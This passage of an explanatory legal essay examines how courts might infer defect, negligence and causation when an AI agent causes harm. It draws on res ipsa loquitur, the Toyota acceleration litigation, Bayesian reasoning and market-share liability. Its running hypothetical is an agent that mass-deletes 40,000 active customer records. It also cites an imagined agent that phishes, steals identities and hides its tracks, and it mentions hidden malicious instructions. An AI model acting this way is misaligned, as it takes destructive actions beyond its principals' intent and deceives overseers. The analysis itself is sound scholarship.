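The complaints about Claude in 2025 looked like one problem but had three causes. Failures that occur close together may also be unrelated. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Many people had suspected AI or a cyberattack.

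Chance produces such clusters more often than people expect. If major outages were independent and happened once a week on average, the probability of five or more in a given week would be only about 0.4%. But there are 52 weeks in a year, so about one year in six would include such a week. The proportion would be higher if any seven consecutive days counted as a week. People also pay more attention to the fourth and fifth outages because of the first three.

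A common cause is still possible, but establishing one takes evidence from each case. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch security flaws that AI had found. Patches can cause faults, and other organisations were patching for the same reason, so the rush could partly explain their outages too. But Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. If two other customers of the developer lost records in the same week as the retailer, investigators should find out whether those customers were running the updated version, and then replay their jobs on the old one.

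## When is a failure itself proof of fault or defect?

Nobody can replay the deletion if the developer has discarded the old version or the logs are incomplete. The retailer may then have to argue from the failure itself that something must have been wrong with the agent, because a sound agent doesn't delete 40,000 active customers. Courts have accepted such arguments for more than 150 years, but only under certain conditions.

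### A barrel of flour

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's premises in Liverpool and hit a man walking past. The man had no evidence of who had been handling the barrel or what they had done wrong. The court held that he didn't need any, because barrels rarely fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. One of the judges used the phrase *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which became the name of the rule.

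The doctrine keeps the ordinary civil standard of proof. In *Atlanta Coca-Cola & C. Co. v. Burke*, a Georgia court explained that it applies this standard to an extraordinary event, so the jury may infer negligence if that is the most probable explanation. But the claimant must identify what caused the damage. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1965) rejected the claim of a man with an eye injury because he could not establish what had hit him. The retailer can meet this requirement because its logs show which model deleted the records.

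The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises the law in *Restatements*, which courts often follow. Under section 17 of its Restatement (Third) on physical and emotional harm, a jury may infer negligence if two things are true:

- the accident is of a type that ordinarily happens because a certain class of people or companies was negligent; and
- the defendant is the relevant member of that class.

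When the failure itself supports an inference of negligence, the claimant has met the burden of production on negligence and reaches the jury without further evidence of what the defendant did wrong. The jury may reject the inference, and the burden of persuasion normally stays with the claimant.

Section 3 of the separate Restatement on products allows a similar inference, but of a defect and not of carelessness. It also has two elements:

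- the incident was of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of a product defect; and
- in the particular case, it was not solely the result of causes other than a defect that existed when the product was sold.

A claimant who offers evidence of both meets the burden of production on defect without identifying the defect. According to *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article about the products Restatement, case law in every American jurisdiction allows this in some form. Porter (2026), a federal appeals judge, calls it the malfunction theory and notes that claimants typically use it when the product has been lost or destroyed. In the case before Porter, a driver said her Ford's airbags had gone off spontaneously and made her crash.

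### Two cars that went out of control

In *Jenkins v. General Motors Corporation* (1971), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld a jury's award of $425,000 to a passenger who was permanently paralysed in a crash at age 16. The car, a two-month-old Corvair, had suddenly veered off a straight, level road in Georgia, and there was no sign of speeding, drinking or bad driving. The passenger argued that a factory worker had left a nut in the rear suspension too loose and that it had worked its way off. General Motors replied that the crash had broken the suspension, but marks on the axle suggested that it had been out of position before the impact. The court said that jurors could draw reasonable inferences "even if some speculation and conjecture was required".

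Nobody had seen the loose nut in the factory, so the jury had to infer carelessness. But the claimant had a specific theory and physical evidence for it, which made a much stronger case than the mere fact that a new car had swerved.

The claimants lost in *Lawrence v. General Motors Corporation* (Higginbotham, 1996). Gwendolyn Lawrence's Pontiac shot forward into a tree about 25 yards away, reaching perhaps 40 or 50 miles an hour. Her expert blamed a plastic sleeve on the cruise-control cable and suggested that a longer one might have prevented the accident. A jury found the car defective, but Higginbotham reversed the verdict because the evidence did not satisfy Louisiana's product liability statute. The Lawrences had to show that the sleeve differed from General Motors' specifications or from the sleeves in identical cars to prove a construction defect. They needed an alternative design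 whose benefits outweighed its costs to prove a design defect, and their expert had not shown that a longer sleeve would fit.

The opinion doesn't discuss whether the surge itself suggested a defect. That argument would have been weak, because the car was about six years old, had been partly under water and had done nearly 100,000 miles. The retailer's model had been in service for three days, so there was less time for anything else to have gone wrong. A statute like Louisiana's would still be an obstacle. Every copy of the update has the same weights, so the retailer could not compare its copy with a sound one, but it could offer the old version as an alternative design.

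### Toyota and the cars that sped up

An instructive dispute about unexplained failures in software concerns Toyota. In the 2002 Camry, the company replaced the mechanical link between accelerator pedal and throttle with sensors, a motor and a computer. Over about a decade, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, received some 3,000 reports of Toyotas accelerating suddenly. The reports alleged 93 deaths, and the agency had confirmed five of them, according to the Associated Press's *Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas* (2011). NHTSA had found two mechanical causes, pedals that stuck and pedals that got trapped under floor mats. Congress asked whether the electronics could be a third, and NHTSA brought in NASA engineers.

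NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) found that complaints of sudden acceleration typically ran at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year. Complaints did not rise consistently across Toyota's models when the electronic throttle was introduced, but they did rise after publicity. NASA's engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to a runaway throttle and subjected six complainants' cars to electromagnetic interference. They described two ways the electronics could open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code, one requiring two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors and the other a software malfunction that the monitoring system missed. In one pedal they found a tin whisker that had caused the first of the two electrical faults, but they found no case of both faults together and no path to a runaway throttle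 in the software.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the wide throttle openings that drivers had described, but added that its failure to find proof did not rule them out. U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood omitted that caveat when he said in a department statement, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Testing six cars could not support so strong a claim. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 years of driving, each of the six would have to run for 50,000 years to give a 95% chance of seeing it once. NASA's engineers introduced faults deliberately so that they did not have to wait for them to occur, but they could only introduce faults they had thought of.

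NHTSA's deputy administrator said that most drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. The Motor Report's *Toyota US* gives the supporting figure as 35 of 58 crashes, which includes crashes with no data as well as those in which the driver had not braked or had only partly braked. The crashes with no data shouldn't count as evidence of anything. *Texas Attorney Asks NHTSA for Tire Investigation*, from Safety Research & Strategies, a firm that is highly critical of the agency, says that a 1989 report for NHTSA assumed tests should be able to reproduce any intermittent electronic fault, so investigators tended to blame the driver when they couldn't. The electronics engineer Antony Anderson objected that, under this rule, most intermittent faults would not count as faults. An engineer who reran the retailer's agent 20 times without reproducing the failure and then blamed the employee would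 be making the same mistake.

Two juries reached opposite results in October 2013. In Los Angeles, jurors cleared Toyota in the death of Noriko Uno. Another car had struck her 2006 Camry, which then kept going until it hit a telephone pole and a tree (Pritchard, 2013, *Toyota riding momentum in wild acceleration cases*).

The second trial, in Oklahoma, concerned Jean Bookout, whose 2005 Camry sped down an exit ramp in 2007 and crashed into an embankment. She was badly hurt and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. According to the NZ Herald, Toyota's lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. But she had pulled the parking brake, and one tyre had left a 150-foot skid mark. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) quotes her lawyer as saying that Toyota "just couldn't explain those away".

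The jury also heard from Michael Barr, a software engineer who had spent about 18 months on Toyota's code. His slides for the testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, set out how the car could have accelerated out of control. The engine computer ran 24 small programs, called tasks. One of them, known at the trial as Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran the main processor's fail-safes. A single corrupted bit of memory could stop Task X. The throttle might then stick open, the accelerator pedal would have no effect, and most of the fail-safes would stop too. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in a test car, the car sped up for 30 seconds and no fail-safe acted. If the driver was already braking, the remaining fail-safe worked only after the driver had taken their foot completely off the brake, which a frightened driver is very unlikely to do.

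Barr testified that NASA had worked from false information. Toyota had told NASA that the computer's memory corrected flipped bits, but it did not. Toyota had also said that one critical area of memory was at most 41% full, but Barr put the figure at 94%. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the jury that Toyota's methods fell short of accepted practice for software that can kill people.

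Neither expert could say exactly what had happened in Bookout's car. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the software defect with certainty, because restarting the engine erased the evidence. He argued that a failure of Task X was more likely than not, partly because the evidence didn't support other causes. Photographs showed no sign of a trapped pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical fault. The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set punitive damages.

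In a statement included in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr wrote that his team had found the malfunction NASA had looked for. That is true of what the software could do, but no one showed that a bit had flipped in any customer's car without an engineer's help. NASA's complaint figures are still good evidence that electronics did not cause most of the incidents, and the skid marks were good evidence about one of them. The regulator and the Oklahoma jury could both have been right, because they were answering different questions.

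A federal judge addressed the missing explanation more directly in the case of Ida St. John, who crashed her Camry at 83. She had testified that it shot forward as she took her foot off the brake at a stop sign. In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, Selna (2013) accepted that no single expert could say that an identified defect had caused the crash, but held that the law did not require one to. He dismissed the claims of negligence and of a manufacturing defect, and sent the design and warning claims to trial. Toyota had by then settled other owners' claims for economic loss for about $1.6 billion (Insurance Journal, 2013).

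The retailer could not copy Barr's method, because nobody can read a model's weights as Barr read Toyota's code. But it has better evidence of what the system did, since the logs leave no doubt that the agent issued the commands. Much of the Bookout trial, by contrast, was about whether the driver had braked, and NASA noted that Toyota's cars had no way of recording what the software was doing before an incident.

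### How much does one failure prove?

Both Restatement rules use the word "ordinarily", which can be quantified with Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose 5% of releases are defective, and the agent wrongly deletes data in 1 task out of 100 if the release is defective and 1 out of 10,000 if it is sound. The odds of a defect start at 5 to 95. A failure on a randomly chosen task is 100 times as likely with a defective release, so the odds rise to 500 to 95, a probability of 84%. If sound releases instead fail in 1 task out of 1,000, the failure is only 10 times as likely with a defective one, and the probability is 34%.

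The same result is easier to see with 100 releases that each perform a million tasks:

| | Sound releases fail 1 in 10,000 times | Sound releases fail 1 in 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from the 5 defective releases | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures from the 95 sound releases | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| Share of failures from defective releases | 84% | 34% |

Every one of these releases has harmed somebody, including the 95 sound ones, so learning that a particular release lost someone's data leaves the probability that it is defective at 5%. A newspaper can find a terrible failure in any model with millions of users. The failure rate is much more informative. In the first column, about 100 failures in a million tasks would point to a sound release, and 10,000 to a defective one.

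How a lawsuit reached the court determines whether it resembles a random failure. If all victims were equally likely to sue, 84% of the lawsuits in the first column would concern defective releases. If lawyers instead searched each release for one shocking case and sued over it, only 5% would.

The calculation also shows a problem with how people often describe res ipsa loquitur, as a rule for accidents that seldom happen without negligence. That description invites the prosecutor's fallacy, as in Sally Clark's trial. Even if sound releases seldom fail, they may still account for most failures when nearly all releases are sound. Section 17 avoids the fallacy by requiring that this type of accident ordinarily *result from* negligence.

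A jury can judge from common experience how often barrels fall when no one has been careless. Nobody has comparable experience of AI releases, so a court would need evidence of how often sound models fail, and the developer's test results might be the best source. A careful developer can still release a faulty model, so an 84% chance of a defect does not mean an 84% chance of negligence.

### A malfunction rule for AI models

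Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adopt a malfunction doctrine in negligence law. A claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned would meet the burden of production on whether the developer was careless. The jury could then find for the claimant without expert testimony or any other evidence of what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan argues that a bad enough malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either did not take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The claimant would still have to prove causation.

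Ramakrishnan offers two tests for what counts as a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it engages in humanlike conduct that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear or concrete expectation of safety held by its user or by other people. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would be malfunctioning under both tests.

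The retailer would do better with the second test. An employee who deleted 40,000 customers out of spite would have committed a serious wrong, but one who misread an instruction might only have been clumsy, and it is hard to say which the agent resembles. The retailer's expectation is easier to state: after a year of occasional errors, it could not claim to have expected that the agent would never delete an active customer, but it could reasonably have expected the agent not to delete 40,000 in one job. The developer would reply that an instruction to clear out anything that looks unused made even that expectation unclear. Negligence law might also offer the retailer little compensation for purely financial loss, a limit that Ramakrishnan wants courts to relax when a model behaves like a serious wrongdoer.

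One reason for the proposal is that victims may struggle to find an expert. Many of the people who understand these models have worked for the developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study new models. Another reason is that developers who take care would still have a defence. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars choosing between two ways of releasing a model, one that risks a trillion dollars of damage and one that risks five trillion. Strict liability would bankrupt the developer in either case, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer way, but it would have one if care might save it from liability.

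A rule that makes claims easier to prove could lead claimants' lawyers to uncover less about how developers work. Ramakrishnan takes this objection seriously but thinks it unfair to make people with good claims pay for investigations that benefit everyone else. Lawyers would also still have some reason to investigate, because evidence of outrageous conduct can lead to punitive damages. The early suits against OpenAI already include detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

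Bryan Casey had made a similar argument in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019), before large language models were in wide use. He thought courts could handle robot accidents under negligence law, using res ipsa loquitur to help victims who can't work out what went wrong inside the machine.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that the opacity of AI systems is often not the main obstacle to assigning liability. Many legal standards depend on outcomes, not on anyone's state of mind or how a system reached its decision. A court can ask whether the developer acted reasonably, whether the design was defective, or whether a chatbot's statement was defamatory, without knowing why the model behaved as it did. They think the harder problem is choosing which rules should govern which uses of AI, since no single rule will suit them all.

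An outcome standard works for most of what a court has to judge. The retailer can show that deleting its customer records was unacceptable without knowing why the agent did it. But the standard doesn't identify the cause of the deletion, and either the update or the employee's rewording could still have caused it.

### Objections and replies

Developers often say that their models make mistakes. If a developer has published a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for sound releases, customers should expect occasional failures, and by the calculation above a failure is weak evidence of a defect. This is a good objection if the failure is of the kind the developer described, but a published rate for wrongly deleting single records would not cover the loss of 40,000. A known failure rate can also help the claimant, who can argue directly that the developer was careless to release the model despite it.

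Users can also make a sound model fail by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, and someone might have hidden a malicious instruction in a file that the agent read. The second element of the products rule deals with this by requiring evidence that the incident was not *solely* the result of other causes. The retailer could use its logs to show that nobody had manipulated the agent. The rewording would not defeat the claim if replays gave the same result as in the earlier example, where the update and the added sentence each did little harm alone.

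A related objection is that the developer did not control the agent on the day. Older versions of res ipsa loquitur required the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, and here the retailer wrote the instructions and granted the permissions. Ford made this argument about one of its vehicles, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1972) replied that control matters at the time of the probable negligence, not at the time of the injury. For an AI model, that would usually be during training and testing. Section 17 doesn't mention control, and Ramakrishnan thinks the idea does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones.

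If both companies were at fault, a court can divide the loss. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, describes a case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, would make everyone who controls an AI agent jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. This would help the retailer's customers, but the retailer, as one of the parties in control, could have to pay the full amount.

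The malfunction theory also fits best when a single item leaves the production line faulty, like the Corvair with its loose nut. A flaw in a model is in every copy, so it looks like a design defect, which claimants usually have to prove by weighing risks against benefits or by proposing a better design. Ramakrishnan agrees that these flaws are probably not manufacturing defects, but points out that the rule is meant to spare victims of obvious malfunctions the expense of proving fault, and that this reason applies equally to design flaws. Some courts already find a design defective when a product is less safe than consumers expect, and most of those cases resemble res ipsa loquitur. The St. John ruling gives some support for extending the rule to design, since the claim that survived without identifying a specific defect was the design claim. A finding against one copy casts doubt on all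 of them, but one jury does not settle the matter for every customer, as the two Camry verdicts show.

The most serious objection for the retailer may be that the evidence still exists. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Fish* (1960), the Arkansas Supreme Court refused to apply res ipsa loquitur to a truck's brake because the brake had survived the accident and the claimant could examine it. The court called the doctrine a rule of necessity, for cases where direct evidence is not readily available. A developer that had kept both versions of its model could likewise argue that the retailer should run the replays. But the same court allowed the doctrine in *Lambert v. Markley* (1973), where nobody could prove the exact cause of a wheel's failure and the claimant did not have equal access to information about it. If the developer gives the retailer's experts both versions and enough computing time, a judge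 could fairly expect the experts to run the replays. If the developer refuses, or has deleted the old version, it should not be able to object that the retailer is relying on the failure alone.

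## How do courts link a company's carelessness to harm they cannot trace?

Even if the jury infers from the size of the deletion that the developer was careless, or the e-mail about the dropped tests proves it, the retailer must also show that the carelessness made a difference. Open Casebook's *Causation* reproduces the rule from section 26 of the Restatement (Third), under which wrongful conduct must normally be a but-for cause of the harm. Only the careless part of the conduct counts. A driver with an expired licence who hits a child running into the road has done something wrong and caused an injury, but a valid licence would not have prevented the collision. Scholars sometimes call this requirement *tortious-aspect causation*.

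For the retailer, this means proving that the dropped tests would have exposed the fault and that the developer would then have acted. Suppose the tests would have consisted of 200 clean-up jobs with ordinary instructions. In the earlier replays, the updated version made a mass deletion in 3 runs out of 1,000 when its instructions did not include the employee's added sentence. At that rate, the chance that 200 jobs would include at least one mass deletion is

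1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ = 0.45.

Suppose there is also an 80% chance that the developer would have fixed the update or held it back after seeing a mass deletion. The tests would then have had a 36% chance (0.45 × 0.8) of saving the records. The retailer can prove that the developer was careless and that the update caused the loss, but it cannot prove that the carelessness probably caused the loss.

This calculation doesn't depend on understanding the model. If the developer kept the version it released, an expert can run the jobs that the developer skipped, and repeat them to see how often they would have caught the fault. The result depends heavily on the test plan. If the plan had included loosely worded instructions like the employee's, the failure rate would have been 4.2%, and 200 jobs would almost certainly have exposed the problem. How the developer would have responded depends on its staff,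 and its records of earlier releases may show whether it held back versions that failed in similar ways.

### Weil's argument and Ramakrishnan's reply

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks that victims of AI will often find this kind of proof impossible. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing e-mails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the thefts. Deciding not to build or deploy the system does not count as such a precaution under current law, according to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's longer argument.

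Weil therefore wants developers to be strictly liable for the harm their models cause, and helped design a Rhode Island bill that would apply a version of this rule to AI conduct that would be a tort if a person did it. Under the bill, the developer would be liable to innocent third parties if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Such a law might help the retailer's customers, but the retailer would find it harder to claim to be an innocent third party because it wrote the agent's instructions.

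Ramakrishnan argues that a decision to release a model can be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If the careless act is the release itself, causation is much easier to prove, because a model that was never released could not have deleted the retailer's records. But the retailer would have to persuade a jury that no reasonable developer would have released the update, which is harder than proving that the developer skipped some tests.

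Ramakrishnan also replies that courts often relax the rules on causation when an entire category of deserving claimants would otherwise lose. They can do this quietly because a jury usually gives one verdict on both carelessness and causation. A judge who has seen strong evidence of carelessness can let a weak case on causation go to the jury. According to the Restatement's commentary, many courts are lenient when the wrongdoing is clear, especially if the claimant has done everything reasonably possible to gather evidence. A retailer that could have replayed the agent's job but didn't would therefore have a poor claim to leniency.

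Strict liability would not remove every problem of causation. The victims of a cyberattack, for example, would still have to show that the attacker used the developer's model. Ramakrishnan suspects that judges would continue to consider carelessness in such cases without admitting it. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree partly about how much to expect of lawsuits. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to an article in which Ramakrishnan and two co-authors gave tort law a subsidiary role, mainly to fill gaps until there is proper regulation.

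### When evidence of carelessness helps to prove causation

One of the relaxed rules that Ramakrishnan cites comes from Judge Guido Calabresi's decision in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). The government admitted that its staff had carelessly prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz twice the maximum dose of Danocrine, a drug for endometriosis. She took the double dose for a month and later developed primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and fatal lung disease. Hardly anyone had taken so much of the drug, so no epidemiological study was possible. Her lung specialist blamed the drug because her symptoms began soon after she started taking it and he had ruled out the other drugs known to cause the disease. But the staff had been careless only in prescribing too much, and she might have fallen ill on the correct dose.

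Calabresi upheld an award of about $1 million under the *causal-link rule*. If an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. The defendant can then offer evidence that it did not. In an older case about a night-time collision with an unlit vehicle, the judge suggested that a full moon or very bright street lamps might have been enough to rebut that conclusion. Calabresi did not have to rely on the rule alone, because the specialist had also testified that the overdose, and not just the drug, was responsible.

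The retailer's case fits this rule well. Developers test how agents handle deletions to prevent them from deleting the wrong records, which is what this agent did. The retailer could probably get to a jury on that basis. The developer could respond by running the dropped tests and showing that they would probably have found nothing.

The rule's weakness is that the claimant doesn't have to show *how much* the carelessness raised the risk. If dropping the tests raised the rate of mass deletions from 2 to 3 in 100,000, as few as one in three deletions might be due to the carelessness, but every victim could use the rule. Abraham (2013) calls *Zuchowicz* the most "salient and provocative" example of what he terms self-proving causation, and observes that often we have only intuition to judge whether a case has been classified correctly. Few people have a sound intuition about what 200 test jobs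 would reveal, though most have one about driving without lights.

Many courts apply a narrower rule when a defendant failed to warn of a danger. The claimant would normally have to prove that they would have followed a warning, but these courts presume it, which lawyers call the *heeding presumption*. Suppose the developer knew that the update took loose clean-up instructions too literally, but told nobody. The court would presume that the retailer would have reworded its instructions if it had known. The developer could try to rebut this by showing that the retailer had ignored its earlier advice to have a person approve bulk deletions. The presumption covers only what the retailer would have done. The evidence that different instructions would have saved the records comes from the replays, which indicate a probability of 93% or more.

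### When carelessness destroys the evidence

In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (Tobriner, 1970), the California Supreme Court went further and shifted the burden of persuasion to the defendant. A man and his five-year-old son had drowned in a motel pool. A guest had seen them playing on floating rafts and found their bodies more than half an hour later. State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign saying there was none, and the motel had done neither. A jury found for the motel, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial in which the motel would have to prove that the absence of a lifeguard had *not* caused the deaths. One reason was that a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the motel's failure to provide one had deprived the family of evidence.

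The dropped tests resemble the missing lifeguard because they would have protected customers and left a record of how the update behaved. But Tobriner shifted the burden of proof only after the family had shown facts strongly suggesting that a competent lifeguard would have prevented the deaths. A retailer that can show only a 36% chance that the tests would have helped has not met that standard. The developer also may not have broken a safety law, as the motel had.

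A court might accept 36% if it followed Sobeloff (1962) in *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers, Inc*. Robert Gardner, a seaman, was last seen on his ship at about 6 p.m. and did not report for his watch at 11.30. The captain had the ship searched and notified the Coast Guard, but he did not turn back, which would have delayed the ship by half a day at most. The trial judge thought that Gardner had probably gone overboard soon after 6 p.m. and was beyond rescue. The appeals court still held the ship liable. A captain has a duty to attempt a rescue when there is a reasonable possibility of success, and the court held that destroying this possibility is enough to prove causation. Judge Haynsworth, dissenting, accepted the principle but thought that the evidence showed no such possibility, because the night was dark, the currents varied, and nobody knew which part of an 85-mile track to search.

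The retailer could argue that a 36% chance of catching the fault was also a reasonable possibility, and that the developer destroyed that chance. This would extend *Gardner* well beyond its facts. The captain's duty came from the seaman's contract and the custom of the sea, and applied to one man in immediate danger. The retailer's case would be closer to *Gardner* if the developer had promised emergency support and ignored the retailer's calls while the deleted records were still recoverable.

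### Paying for a lost chance

The court in *Gardner* gave the widow full damages for what may have been a small chance. Under the doctrine of *loss of chance*, a court instead compensates the claimant for the chance itself. Simons, in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, describes a doctor whose late diagnosis of cancer raises a patient's risk of death from 30% to 45%. Of every 100 such patients, 45 die, and 30 of them would have died anyway. If nothing more is known about them, the probability that the delay caused any given death is 15/45, or 33%, so under the ordinary rule no family recovers anything.

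There are two ways to calculate a proportional award. Suppose full damages for a death are $1 million.

| Basis of the award | Each award | Total if only the families of the 45 who died can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of survival (from 70% to 55%) | $150,000 | $6.75 million |
| Probability that the delay caused the death (15/45) | $333,333 | $15 million |

The delay caused 15 extra deaths, or $15 million of harm, so the doctor pays the right total under the second method. Under the first, the doctor would pay that total only if all 100 patients, including the 55 who survived, could claim for the lost chance.

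In the retailer's case, the records are already lost, and there was a 36% chance that proper testing would have saved them. If the loss was $2 million, the retailer would receive $720,000. An American court would probably not award this today. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that courts mainly apply loss of chance and similar theories to medical malpractice. He thinks the theories should logically extend to AI that doctors use, but that other victims of AI will struggle to win compensation unless courts or legislatures extend them further. Herbosch points out that the same problem of proof arises in every field, because even a well-trained agent sometimes makes harmful mistakes.

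### When any of several companies could be to blame

In the cases so far, the claimant knew whom to sue. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at the same time and a pellet hit a third, who could not tell whose gun it had come from. The California Supreme Court required each shooter to prove he was not responsible. This rule applies when every defendant was careless and one of them must have caused the harm. Tobriner relied on the decision in the drowning case.

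Suppose the retailer had run agents from two developers through the same database account, and the log recorded only the name of the account. *Summers* would help the retailer only if it could show that both developers had been careless. If only one had been, applying the rule would make a possibly innocent company prove its innocence. The retailer would not need *Summers* to deal with the update and the reworded instructions, because they both contributed to the deletion and are not alternative causes of it.

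When dozens of companies could have caused a harm, the chance that any particular one did is small. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that women took to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and the daughters could rarely find out whose product their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed a daughter to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

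Lior, in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, argues for dividing liability by market share in some AI cases, because a few companies dominate the industry, their models are built in similar ways, and some harms may take years to appear. The rule would also give companies a reason to track where their products go. But Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it outside the DES cases, partly because they ask whether the products are interchangeable.

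AI models are not interchangeable in the way that DES pills were. Suppose three companies' agents cleaned up a bank's records over several years, one of them deleted an important account, and nobody kept the logs:

| Agent | Share of jobs | Wrongful deletions per million jobs | Share of all wrongful deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 15% |
| B | 30% | 2 | 15% |
| C | 10% | 28 | 70% |

Under *Sindell*, the developer of A would pay 60% of the damages for a harm that its agent probably didn't cause, and the developer of C would have little reason to improve its product. A court could correct this by multiplying each agent's share of jobs by its failure rate, which gives the last column. To measure the failure rates, someone would have to test all three agents on the same kind of job, using the versions in service at the time.

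Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the calculation harder still. A developer can count downloads but not how many jobs its model does, and people who retrain the model can change its failure rate. After a cyberattack, a company that runs its own model can search its logs to show that the attacker did not use it. An open-weight developer has no such logs, so under market-share liability it might pay for attacks that involved other models. Under the ordinary rule, which requires proof of causation, it would usually pay nothing. Ramakrishnan points out that this rule rewards developers for choosing the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly remedies this, because a jury can find that releasing the weights was itself careless.

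The leading British case is *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma. Doctors could not establish whose asbestos had caused the disease, so no employer would have been liable under the but-for test. The House of Lords held that each employer was liable if it had materially increased the worker's risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006) the Lords limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so a victim of that disease can again collect the full amount from any one of the liable employers.

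British courts have rarely applied *Fairchild* outside asbestos cases. They require that science cannot identify the source of the harm and that the possible sources cause harm in much the same way. The retailer would not meet the first condition if it could run replays. Someone who had a breakdown after months of talking to three companies' chatbots might meet it, but a court would have to decide whether three differently trained models cause harm in as similar a way as three employers' asbestos.

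### Dividing the blame along the supply chain

Often every company in the chain contributed something. Suppose the retailer's developer had bought some of its training data, and another company had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) for database work. An investigator could test the effect of each party's possible carelessness:

| Party | Possible carelessness | How to test whether it mattered |
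|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Sold examples of scripts that delete without checking | Retrain the model without them |
| Base developer | Dropped the deletion tests | Run the tests now |
| Fine-tuner | Rewarded the agent for finishing quickly | Replay the job without the fine-tuning |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Allowed deletion without a person's approval | Replay the job with approval required |
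| User (the employee) | Added a loose instruction | Replay the job without it |

The retailer could run the tests at the bottom of the table for very little money, but only the developer could run the test at the top, which could cost millions. A court that relies on whatever experiments the parties bring will therefore tend to find causes close to the user and miss those further from the user.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would divide liability by tracing the deliberate choices people made at each stage, from the goal the developer set in training to the wording of the user's prompt. People whose intentions related more specifically to the harmful output would bear more responsibility. Where many companies contributed, Hilbert suggests borrowing from American law on toxic-waste cleanup. As he describes that law, each contributor is liable for its share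 unless it can prove otherwise.

Hilbert doesn't expect to read the shares directly off probabilities, and the replays show why that would fail. Most of the mass deletions needed both the update and the employee's sentence, so the percentages caused by each add up to far more than 100%. A court has to divide the damages by comparing how badly each party behaved. Specific intention is a doubtful guide to that. The employee's sentence was the most specific choice anyone made about what to delete, but with the old version it led to a mass deletion in only 2 of 1,000 replays.

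If the retailer's customers sue the retailer for relying on the agent, they also have difficulty proving that this reliance caused their loss. Herbosch observes that the alternative to an AI agent is often a person, who also makes mistakes. A clerk might have lost a single customer's record too, but a clerk working through 40,000 records one at a time would almost certainly have noticed the mistake before losing them all. Herbosch also argues that a deployer's carelessness should not excuse the developer, because developers would then have a reason to design agents that make deployers look careless rather than less harmful ones.

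### The case against relaxing the rules

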